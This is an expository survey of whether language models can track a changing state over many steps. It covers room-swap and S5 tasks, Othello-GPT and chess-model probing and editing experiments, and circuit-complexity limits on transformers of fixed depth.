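# Whether language models can keep track of a changing state over many steps

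## States, updates and what a language model carries forward

State tracking is the task of giving the correct current state of a system after a sequence of events. A chess player does this when reading through a game without a board, and a programmer does it when working out a variable's value after forty lines of code. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, face the same task whenever a document or conversation describes things that change. Most of them produce text one small piece at a time and have no separate part for storing state. Researchers disagree about whether such a model can track state correctly over a long sequence of events, partly because the evidence is mixed and partly because they mean different things by a "separate part".

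### Five people in five rooms

Five people, A to E, start in rooms 1 to 5. A document lists a series of swaps, one per line, and ends with the question of where everybody is. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave language models documents of this kind with up to 1,000 swaps each.

The state of a system is the set of facts about it at one moment that, together with the next event, are enough to determine what comes next. Here the state is who is in which room, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possibilities. The transition is the rule that gives the new state from the old state and an event. In this example, the two people named swap rooms and the other three stay put. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the update as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state after event $t$,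 $x_t$ is that event and $f$ is the transition. The horizon is the number of updates over which the state must stay correct, so a document with 1,000 swaps has a horizon of 1,000. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark with tasks on financial order books and code repositories, tests how well models answer questions about the final state as the horizon grows.

Two swaps are enough to show that order matters.

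| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A and B swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| then B and C swap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Start again | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B and C swap | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| then A and B swap | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Reversing the order of those two lines leaves A, B and C each in a different room, so a count of who has swapped with whom is not enough to determine the answer. Different histories can also end in the same state. If A and B swap twice, everyone is back home, and nothing that happens later depends on whether those two swaps took place. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) makes this point with a more practical example, a log of which services may write to which databases. An agent that acts on the log does not need the log itself if it keeps enough information to answer the questions it may face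 now and after any further events.

Some kinds of update are less demanding than a swap. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by analogy with variables in a program. A program may set a value permanently, overwrite it with a new one, change it based on its current value (as when a counter goes up by three), or take the new value from another variable, as in a swap. When events only overwrite, as in "A moves to room 4", finding A's room only requires finding the last line about A. But "A and B swapped rooms" puts A wherever B was, which depends on an earlier line, and that line may depend on one before it.

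Overwriting a value erases any earlier mistake about it, but a misread swap leaves the state wrong unless a later mistake happens to cancel the error. In one of Lee's test runs, a program composed the events that a model had read, and a single misreading at event 278 left the state wrong at every later point up to event 43,687.

Researchers often use a slightly more general task in which one event may rearrange all five items at once. They call it the S5 task, after the mathematical name for the set of all rearrangements of five things. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies rearrangements because an older theorem makes it possible to convert many other tasks into this one, including evaluating logical formulas and simulating any machine with a finite number of states. If a standard conjecture holds, five is also the smallest number of items for which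 a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do the task for event sequences of every length.

All this assumes that the reader learns of every swap in full. If the reader learns only that A, starting from room 1, swapped with somebody, four arrangements are possible. The reader does best to keep all four, each with its probability, until more information arrives. This weighted set of possibilities is called a belief state. Learning that C is still in room 3 rules out one of the four. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the general procedure, which alternates between applying the transition to every possibility and reweighting the possibilities by how well each fits the new observation.

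### What passes from one token to the next

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The system splits the text so far into tokens and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A neural network processes the vectors and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Models that work this way are called autoregressive, because each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own earlier output.

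The network is usually a transformer, a fixed stack of layers in which each position can read earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a draft of the textbook's chapter on transformers, put the height of the stack at 12 to 96 layers or more. Every token has its own column in the stack, with one vector per layer. At each layer an operation called attention compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each a weight according to how well it matches, and adds them up:

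$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight and $a_i$ is the sum that position $i$ receives. The full version first transforms each vector and runs several such comparisons in parallel. A small network then processes the result and passes it to the next layer. The model's depth is the number of layers a token's representation passes through before the model produces an output.

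In this design, information moves rightward along the text and upward through the layers, never down, which makes state tracking awkward. Suppose that by layer 6 the column at the end of the first line holds a vector that encodes A2 B1 C3 D4 E5. The tokens of the second line can read that vector only from their own layer 7 upward. If the network uses it to work out A2 B3 C1 D4 E5, the new state is at layer 7 or higher, and the third line can use it only from layer 8 at the earliest. According to Mozer and colleagues, each event pushes the state to a higher layer until no layers are left. A network can use up its layers more slowly by combining swaps in groups instead of one at a time, so the number of layers is not a simple cap on the number of events.

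A model can return a result to its first layer only by writing it as a token. The token enters the next run at that layer, so every layer above can use it. The system also caches the vectors from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but each vector stays fixed at the layer where it was computed. For example, once the model has written "B is in room 3", the whole stack can use that fact at the next token. If the model has only computed the fact at layer 30, the first 30 layers at every later position must do without it or compute it again.

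A recurrent model carries a fixed-size memory from one input to the next and rewrites it each time, directly implementing the equation $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. The state therefore does not have to move up through the layers as it is updated. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found that simple recurrent networks could learn to compose rearrangements with a single layer, while transformers with a fixed number of layers could not.

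The drawback of recurrence is that the model must select what to keep before the question arrives, whereas a transformer keeps the entire history and can select from it afterwards. Full recurrence also requires training to process the text in order, while a transformer can train on all positions at once. A recurrent form doesn't by itself guarantee better state tracking, since Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, two well-known designs with a recurrent form, have much the same theoretical limit as transformers. Newer designs update their memory in more flexible ways. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* notes that one version of Gated DeltaNet can in principle solve every state-tracking task with finitely many states.

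### Three places to keep a state

A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change during a conversation. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the activations (the vectors inside the network) and the text in the context change instead. A state can therefore be stored in the activations, in the text, or outside the model.

When a model tracks a state only in its activations, it writes down no intermediate steps and must answer immediately after reading the last event. Lee tested this on the S5 task with a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, which was right in 296 of 299 cases after one event and in 2 of 299 after two. The much larger Qwen3.8-27B was right in 3 of 100 cases after two events. It typically repeated the latest event as if that were the new state, which gives the right answer after one event if the items start in order, but rarely after more than one.

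A list of events in the text holds the state implicitly, since replaying the events recovers it. The model can also write the state out as it goes in a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), the intermediate text it produces before its answer. The same 27B model answered 96 of 100 two-event cases correctly once it could write intermediate steps.

A store outside the model may be a file, a database or a few lines of code. Lee's is very simple. It holds one whole number, which stands for one of the 120 arrangements. The model only reads the events, and after each one a program looks up the next arrangement in a table.

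Where the state is stored is a separate question from what applies each update. Guo and Guo had one model, Qwen2.5-14B, keep a written ledger of current permissions and rewrite it after every 16 log entries. After 256 entries, its answers were no better than chance. The ledger had room to spare, but the model kept dropping entries it classed as inactive and never restored them. In another arrangement, a model only turned each log line into a structured record, and ordinary code applied the rules. The Qwen model scored 80 percent when it answered from the resulting state. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model itself works out which facts each action changes and writes only those edits. A program then applies them to the previous state, so the model doesn't have to repeat the facts that stay the same.

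The phrase "without an explicit world model" can be read in several ways. The strictest reading allows only activations, so the model must answer without writing anything first. A looser reading lets the model write as much as it likes, provided it does all the updating itself. A still looser one also allows notes in an outside file, as long as no program works out the next state. These cases are easiest to tell apart if "explicit world model" refers only to a distinct component, or a trained output format, whose job is to store the state or predict the next one. An implicit world model then consists of internal representations of a domain's states and rules that arise from predicting sequences. Zhu defines a world model much more broadly, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.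 A model's activations may already qualify under that definition, so two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model tracked the state without a world model.

### Knowing the map and keeping one's place

Knowing a city's layout is different from knowing where you are in it. Someone who has memorized the street map can doze off on a bus and wake up with no idea which corner they're at, while a visitor with turn-by-turn directions can reach the right door without a map.

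In the room example, the structure of the domain consists of five people, five rooms and the rule that a swap exchanges two people. Location is who is in which room after line 57. Engineers have long treated working out the structure and finding the location as different problems. Zhu describes the first as system identification, which works out unknown rules from records of how a system behaved, and the second as filtering, which estimates the hidden state of a system whose rules are known.

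Evidence that a model knows the update rules is easily mistaken for evidence that it knows the current state, and vice versa. A model that proposes legal chess moves in most positions has learned a good deal about the rules, but it may still have the wrong position in its activations at move 50, and that error wouldn't show that it has the rules wrong. Guo and Guo come close to separating the two. They measured how reliably Qwen2.5-14B rated permitted requests above forbidden ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model read the full log, the score fell from 0.85 on the shortest logs to 0.53 on logs of 256 events. When it read the current state instead, the score stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 at every length. The model could use the permissions well once it had them, so much of its trouble was in locating the current state. It is less clear whether it also knew the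 update rules well, because a program had already done all the updating in that condition. When the model was given cleanly parsed updates and told to apply them to a table itself, it fell to 59 percent.

Researchers can't tell from wrong answers alone which kind of knowledge is missing, so they also look inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as B's room, from a model's internal activations. Success on new texts shows that the information is present but, as Li and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. In an intervention, researchers change an internal activation and check whether the model's output changes as predicted. For example, they might replace the activations from a text that puts B in room 3 with those from a text that puts B in room 1. If the answer changes to room 1, the model was relying on what they replaced.

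Some researchers hold that a model trained only on sequences of moves can build an internal state, which probes can read and interventions can alter. Critics argue from the architecture that a fixed number of layers cannot keep updating a state indefinitely, however well the model has learned the rules. Defenders of reasoning traces reply that written intermediate steps can carry the state, because the model runs through all its layers again after each token it writes. Others hold that tasks with many steps need a separate world model to store the state or compute the next one.

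## The case that models build an internal state from move sequences

Some researchers think a model trained only on lists of moves from a board game learns to represent the board, even though it never sees one. They point out that whether a move is legal depends on where the pieces are, which depends on all the moves so far. There are far too many possible games to memorize, so a model that continues unfamiliar games correctly must be computing something from the moves, and the position is the most useful thing it could compute. Training strengthens any internal computation that reduces prediction error, and representing the position reduces it a great deal.

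The rival explanation is that the model has learned correlations, often called surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which. Either explanation can account for legal play. But if the model computes the board, researchers should be able to find it in the activations, and changing it there should change the moves. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, had already trained transformers on chess games and tested their grasp of the position with simple prompts. They judged the models by their answers and did not look for the board in the activations.

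### A board nobody showed the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the center. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs change color. If black opens at E3, for example, the white disc on E4 turns black because it is trapped between E3 and the black disc on E5. White can reply at F3, which traps the same disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. E4 does not appear in the record of these moves, "E3, F3", so a reader needs the position before each move to work out the position after it, as with the room swaps.

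In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies next to B4. On new games, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To test for memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Only 0.02 percent of its predictions were illegal on sequences that were not in its training data. A copy trained on only about 140,000 championship games did much worse, with 5.17 percent illegal predictions.

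They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the extra layer may have let the probe compute the board when the model had not. The untrained network provides some evidence against this, because its activations also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe still got about a quarter of its squares wrong.

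A probe can't show that the model uses the board, even if it reads the board perfectly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to recovering a word from the ripples that block letters make in a pond, which wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word.

Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board. Partway through a prediction, they adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe decoded one disc as the opposite color. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers also draw on the activations at earlier moves, which still encode the real board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal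 moves left out. Across 1,000 positions, this count averaged 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it.

On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is the hardest to explain by surface statistics, because no game in the training data passed through such a board.

### Mine and yours

The linear probe had failed because of how the discs were labeled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at its best layer, up from about 75 percent with black and white labels.

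A little arithmetic explains the jump. Suppose the network stores a number $m$ for each occupied square, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Let $p$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The color of the disc, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times p$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of $m$ and $p$, and no weighted sum has the same sign as their product in all four cases. When a disc stays black for ten moves, the network's code for it alternates between +1 and −1, so a linear probe trained to detect "black" finds a signal that cancels out. The probe can still detect empty squares, which presumably explains much of its accuracy under the old labels. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it succeeded with either labeling.

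"Mine" and "yours" also suit this task better as categories, because one network predicts both players' moves and both follow the same rules. Some attention heads, the parallel comparisons within a layer, attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so its success shows that the network, rather than the probe, computes the board state. The linear representation also makes that state easy to edit. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the more elaborate method. When they erased a disc by pushing the activations toward "empty", average errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

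Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found the mine-and-yours code, and then tested smaller networks. A linear probe could read much of the board even in one-layer models, the smallest of which played legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Editing that board changed the moves in the expected way in a four-layer model with a single attention head per layer, but not in a one-layer model. The one-layer models are therefore a real example of the problem Millière and Buckner illustrate with their pond, since a probe can read a board that the models don't seem to use.

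More recent work suggests that the code has some internal organization. An ordinary set of linear probes learns each combination of square and color from scratch. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) introduces a probe that has separate sets of vectors for squares and colors, and combines them. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) fitted a probe of this kind with 58 percent as many parameters as the ordinary one. It read 99.2 percent of squares correctly, compared with 99.4 percent for the ordinary probe.

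### Human chess games and altered rules

The copy of Othello-GPT trained on human games made more illegal predictions than the one trained on 20 million random games, and the linear methods worked poorly on it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. Karvonen trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello dataset, written out character by character in standard notation. The larger model, with 16 layers, played legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. It was not reciting memorized games, since all 100 games in a sample had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn.

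A chess square has 13 possible contents, counting empty. A linear probe identified the right one 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.7 percent on an untrained network. Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 percent to 92.0 percent. Without the edit, the illegal moves were usually attempts to move the missing piece. The method was somewhat imprecise. In one example, deleting a pawn also weakened the model's internal representation of the other pawns.

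The chess model also learned to represent player skill, which Othello-GPT had no reason to learn. A probe could tell weak players from strong ones with about 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 69 percent on an untrained network. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so this result is expected if training builds representations of whatever helps prediction.

The Othello result has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy and finding similar board features across the models.

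In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs change color. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards, depending on the game. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the network's internal board in the other nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe. The network represented the board in largely the same way for both games, with a separate signal in the middle layers for which rules applied.

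Chawla and colleagues also changed that signal. They took move lists that were legal in both games and looked at next moves that only one game allows. The network initially gave 48 percent of the probability to the moves allowed only in ordinary Othello. Pushing the signal toward the variant cut this to 1 percent, and pushing it the other way raised it to 68 percent. This is about as direct as evidence of learned structure gets, because the experimenters changed the rules the network followed without changing the record of moves.

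### Sixty moves in plain view

The Othello experiments don't establish that a model which builds an internal board also updates it move by move. Only 60 squares are free at the start, so a game lasts at most 60 moves, and the whole record stays in the model's context. Karvonen's chess model likewise has the full text of the game in its context, up to 1,023 characters. Both models can therefore work out the board again from the record at every position, without carrying it over from the previous move.

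The architecture pushes a model to recompute the board from the list of moves at each step instead of updating the previous board. If the board is complete only at layer 5 after move 30, the first layers at move 31 can't use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the general constraint.

Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT encodes which discs have just flipped, which is the difference between the old board and the new one. A recurrent model could apply these differences one after another. A transformer working this way would face the same limit as before. The researchers note that it would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, and Othello-GPT has eight.

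### A bag of heuristics

The model has eight layers, yet it produces a board that takes up to 60 successive updates to work out. Finding the occupied squares is easy because discs never leave the board. A square is occupied if it is one of the four center squares or if its name appears anywhere in the record. Attention can check this in one step, and a probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9 percent accuracy before the first layer had finished. Color is harder to work out because it depends on the flips.

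Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for the neurons that work out the color of each disc. When a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The neuron checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not by whom, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the mistake. It also doesn't apply the rule to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

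Researchers found neurons in Othello-GPT's later layers that detect the patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Such neurons in three of the layers covered 75 percent of the 1,036 relevant patterns. Their best guess was that the model uses a large collection of local rules that are usually right, rather than a single compact algorithm, and that when the rules conflict, their combined effect determines the output. They could not rule out that the model also has a compact algorithm.

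*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports much of this picture. Short decision rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. The researchers then switched off the neurons associated with a given pattern. For squares away from the center, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below a hundredth of its former value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but in most cases the move kept more than a hundredth of its probability without them, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

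This seems to undermine the whole argument. The real rule of Othello, that a move flips the discs it traps, applies on every square and at every stage of the game. If Othello-GPT has only a collection of separate rules for particular squares, its internal representation of the board may be reliable only for the sort of game it was trained on.

A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post replied that any algorithm looks like a patchwork when it runs in parallel. For example, a circuit can add two numbers in a small, fixed number of steps, even though each gate performs a trivial logical operation that doesn't resemble addition. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a machine ran them all at once. On this view, the question is whether a short description can generate the entire list of rules. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT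 computes its world model*, tested neurons against a family of rules that each require a certain number of "mine" discs in a given direction, followed by a "yours" disc. This gives the reply some support, although Maar supplied the template.

The reply is right on its main point. Local rules can jointly compute a state, and the interventions show that the network relies on that state, whatever mechanism produces it. Another reader thought this patchwork of local rules might be close to the best that eight layers can do.

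But an adder built for eight-digit numbers can't add eighty-digit ones. As the first reader says, each input size needs its own circuit, and one short description covers the whole family of circuits. Even if such a description exists for Othello-GPT's rules, the trained network contains only the circuit for games of up to 60 moves.

### Late in the game

Nanda and colleagues recorded the layer at which the complete board first became readable and the layer at which the predicted moves first became correct. From about move 30 onward, the moves were often correct before the full board was readable, and toward the end of the game the board readings became less accurate. The network may not need the full board once most empty squares are legal moves, or the board may become hard to compute and the network may use a simpler method instead. It still uses its board representation at this stage,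 since editing that representation after move 30 cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits worked best early in the game, and they suspect that the network relies on surface statistics later. Their late edits may have had less effect because they edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited all the layers. In the mixed network of Chawla and colleagues, the squares on which the two games disagree became steadily harder to read in the variant as the game went on.

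In the newest test, Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT play 1,000 whole games by itself, drawing each move from the model's own probabilities, and 885 of them were legal from beginning to end. The original error rate of 0.01 percent counts only the model's top choice, so it isn't directly comparable to this result, which involves 58 draws per game from the full range of the model's predictions. An average risk of about 0.2 percent per move is enough to make 11.5 percent of games illegal. An illegal move also doesn't prove that the model represented the board incorrectly, since it may represent the board correctly and still give a small probability to an illegal square.

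Together, these experiments make a strong case that next-move training can teach a network what a board is and how the legal moves depend on it. Testing whether a network can keep track of the board over hundreds of moves requires a longer game. One variant in *MetaOthello* could provide it, because trapped discs come off the board instead of changing color, which frees up squares and lets play continue well past 60 moves. However, Chawla and colleagues capped all their games at 60 moves, and their networks learned a separate vector for each of the 59 positions in the move sequence and none for later positions. These networks can't process a longer game, so the test would require training a new one.

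## The case that a fixed number of layers cannot keep updating a state

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and its games end by move 60. Skeptics argue that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot keep updating a state if events keep arriving. Their argument rests on the architecture alone, so it would apply even to a model that had learned the rules of its domain perfectly. The rigorous version is a theorem, but it depends on an unproved conjecture and covers only some kinds of update.

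### Why the layers run out

A transformer that computes each state from the one before it pushes the state up by at least one layer per event. If $\ell_t$ is the layer at which it finishes computing the state after event $t$, then

$$\ell_t \ge \ell_{t-1} + 1$$

A model with 48 layers can therefore make at most 48 such updates, and fewer if one update takes several layers.

Mozer and colleagues argue that problems with state tracking start long before a model reaches its top layer. In one of their examples, Fred takes the day off, picks up his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first assumed a river bank but, when asked, answered that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. Newer models make this mistake much less often. Experiments by Lepori and colleagues on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, may explain it. The model settled on one meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers,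 and the shallow layers at later words had no access to that meaning.

One remedy is to run the same layers several times before producing a token. Such a looped transformer gets more depth from the same weights, but Mozer and colleagues point out that this only raises the limit on the number of updates. Running 48 layers ten times gives the network an effective depth of 480 layers. It still processes all positions in parallel, and each state must still be computed in a higher layer than the one before it, so no layer is left for the 481st update. Removing the limit would require full recurrence, in which the top layer's output at one token feeds into the bottom layer at the next.

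The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the network computes every intermediate state. Finding the final arrangement after 1,000 swaps doesn't require knowing the arrangement after swap 517. Mozer and colleagues accept that for some updates, a layer can compute the combined effect of many events at once.

### Combining events before applying them

A network can combine two consecutive swaps into one rearrangement without first working out who was where. With eight swaps, it can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, which leaves four rearrangements. A second round leaves two and a third leaves one, which the network applies to the starting arrangement. This works because the network can group the swaps in any way, as long as it keeps them in order. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,000 swaps take ten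 rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can do this for any system with a finite number of states. Their construction handles a sequence of length $n$ with

$$d = 4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds. Six rounds take 29 layers, so a 32-layer model can handle sequences of length 64. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which leaves out the rounding.) An 80-layer model has room for 18 rounds, enough for a length of about 262,000. The layers do run out in the end, but every four extra layers double the length that the model can handle.

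Mozer and colleagues object that although this proof shows how to construct such a network, training might never find it. Merrill and Sabharwal partly answer this objection with experiments on the A5 task, which is the S5 task restricted to the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences, labeled with the correct state after every event. Then they recorded how far into a sequence the best model of each depth stayed at least 95 percent accurate. Doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the proof. The fitted line gives about 23 events for 6 layers and about 310 for 24.

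Widening the network helped far less, with each doubling of a six-layer model's width adding only about seven events. Training can evidently find solutions that use depth efficiently, at least with this much data and this many labels. But the training sequences were up to 1,024 events long, and the experiment didn't test whether the models could handle sequences longer than those in training.

Some systems allow an even better method. To tell whether a light is on after 1,000 presses of its switch, a network only has to count the presses and check whether the total is odd. One layer can do this, because attention adds up information from all positions at once. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a solution a "shortcut" if it needs far fewer layers than there are events. They found a two-layer shortcut for tracking a token that moves left and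 right along a corridor and stops at the walls.

Their general result builds on a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes that any system with finitely many states can be assembled from simple parts arranged in a chain, somewhat as whole numbers can be assembled from primes. The parts are memory cells that events overwrite, counters that wrap around to zero and, for some systems, more complicated groups of rearrangements that can't be broken down further. If memory cells and counters are enough, the system is called solvable, and a transformer can track it with a number of layers that doesn't depend on the number of events, though the network may have to be extremely wide. Three or four people swapping rooms form a solvable system, but five people don't.

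### Why five people are harder than four

The formal limit comes from the theory of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that signals pass through once, from input to output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. Researchers sort problems by how fast the circuits that solve them must grow as the input gets longer.

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length, such as its square or cube. Each gate can read any number of signals and check whether at least a set number of them are on. In the class NC1, each gate reads at most two signals, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most researchers believe it contains more.

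A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls into TC0. The main operation in attention is adding up numbers from all earlier positions, and a circuit of fixed depth can add any quantity of numbers if they aren't too precise. The proof allows log precision, meaning that the number of bits per number grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to count positions. Each layer is then a circuit of fixed depth, and so is a stack of a fixed number of layers.

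David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the S5 task is as hard as any problem in NC1. His method uses swaps to compute logic. Suppose a document has up to four lines, in this order: A and B swap, B and C swap, A and B swap, B and C swap. The A–B lines appear only if statement X is true, and the B–C lines only if statement Y is true.

| X | Y | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 1 | 2 | 3 |
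| true | false | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| false | true | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| true | true | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If only one statement is true, its two swaps cancel and everyone ends up back in their own room, but if both are true, everyone ends up in the wrong room. So anyone who can work out the final rooms can also tell whether "X and Y" is true.

Evaluating a longer formula requires nesting this trick, with whole sequences of lines in place of the single swaps. With three people, the second level fails because the first level produces only rotations of the three people, and rotations always cancel in this pattern. With four people, the third level fails. With five, suitable rearrangements never cancel, so the nesting can go as deep as the formula requires. Each level makes the document four times as long, so its length stays polynomial for every problem in NC1.

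If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision could solve the S5 task at every length, TC0 would therefore contain all of NC1. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can do this, even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the text.

Nobody has proved that the classes differ. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, describe this as a 40-year-old open problem. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has even proved that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0. The limit on transformers therefore depends on a conjecture, though a widely held one.

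Whether a task belongs to the hard class can depend on how the text describes events. Merrill and colleagues built a chess position in which a sequence of 12 moves swaps the positions of two black pieces while a white piece moves back and forth between two squares. Following a chess game is therefore as hard as the S5 task if the record gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. Standard notation, which Karvonen's chess model read, also names the piece and may make tracking easier.

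The theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length, so it can't explain a particular error on a short input. For any maximum length, some transformer gets every sequence up to that length right. The small Qwen model in Lee's test nearly always failed after just two events, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only nine layers for a sequence of length two, fewer than even small language models have. The model must have failed because it never learned in training to combine two rearrangements in a single pass.

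### Four kinds of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to rank its four kinds of update by difficulty. Each row of the table adds a kind of update to those above it and lists an architecture that can express every task up to that level, at any sequence length.

| Update | Code | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | Transformer with a fixed number of bits per number |
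| Overwrite | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Gated DeltaNet, restricted version |
| Change based on own value | `x = x + 5` | Idealized transformer with log precision |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | Gated DeltaNet, extended version |

In the third row, the values wrap around at some maximum, so the number of states stays finite. The task in the fourth row is harder than the one in the third only when at least five items can change places.

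The idealized transformer uses a simplified form of attention that gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the others. It can handle overwriting by looking up the most recent write, and counters by counting how often each increment occurs and taking the remainder. A counter takes eight layers and a memory cell takes one, so a system made of $k$ parts, $r$ of them counters, takes $k + 7r$ layers regardless of how many events the text describes. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this transformer can express exactly the finite-state tasks in the first three rows.

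Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position at least a little weight. With log precision, they can't express tasks beyond the third row either, and whether they can express everything in it is an open question. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer can't average evenly over a long text, because each position's share eventually rounds to zero. Under most assumptions about its arithmetic, such a transformer can express only write-once tasks.

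### What training finds

Even if some setting of a network's weights would solve a task, training may not find it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 finite-state systems, using sequences of 100 events. For every system, including S5, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 percent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. Many runs were unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training went on.

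The solutions also failed on inputs unlike the training data. During training, the light switch was pressed at half the steps on average, and accuracy dropped when the test used a different share. The networks seem to have counted the presses and learned for each count separately whether the light was on, so they made mistakes on counts they had rarely seen. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

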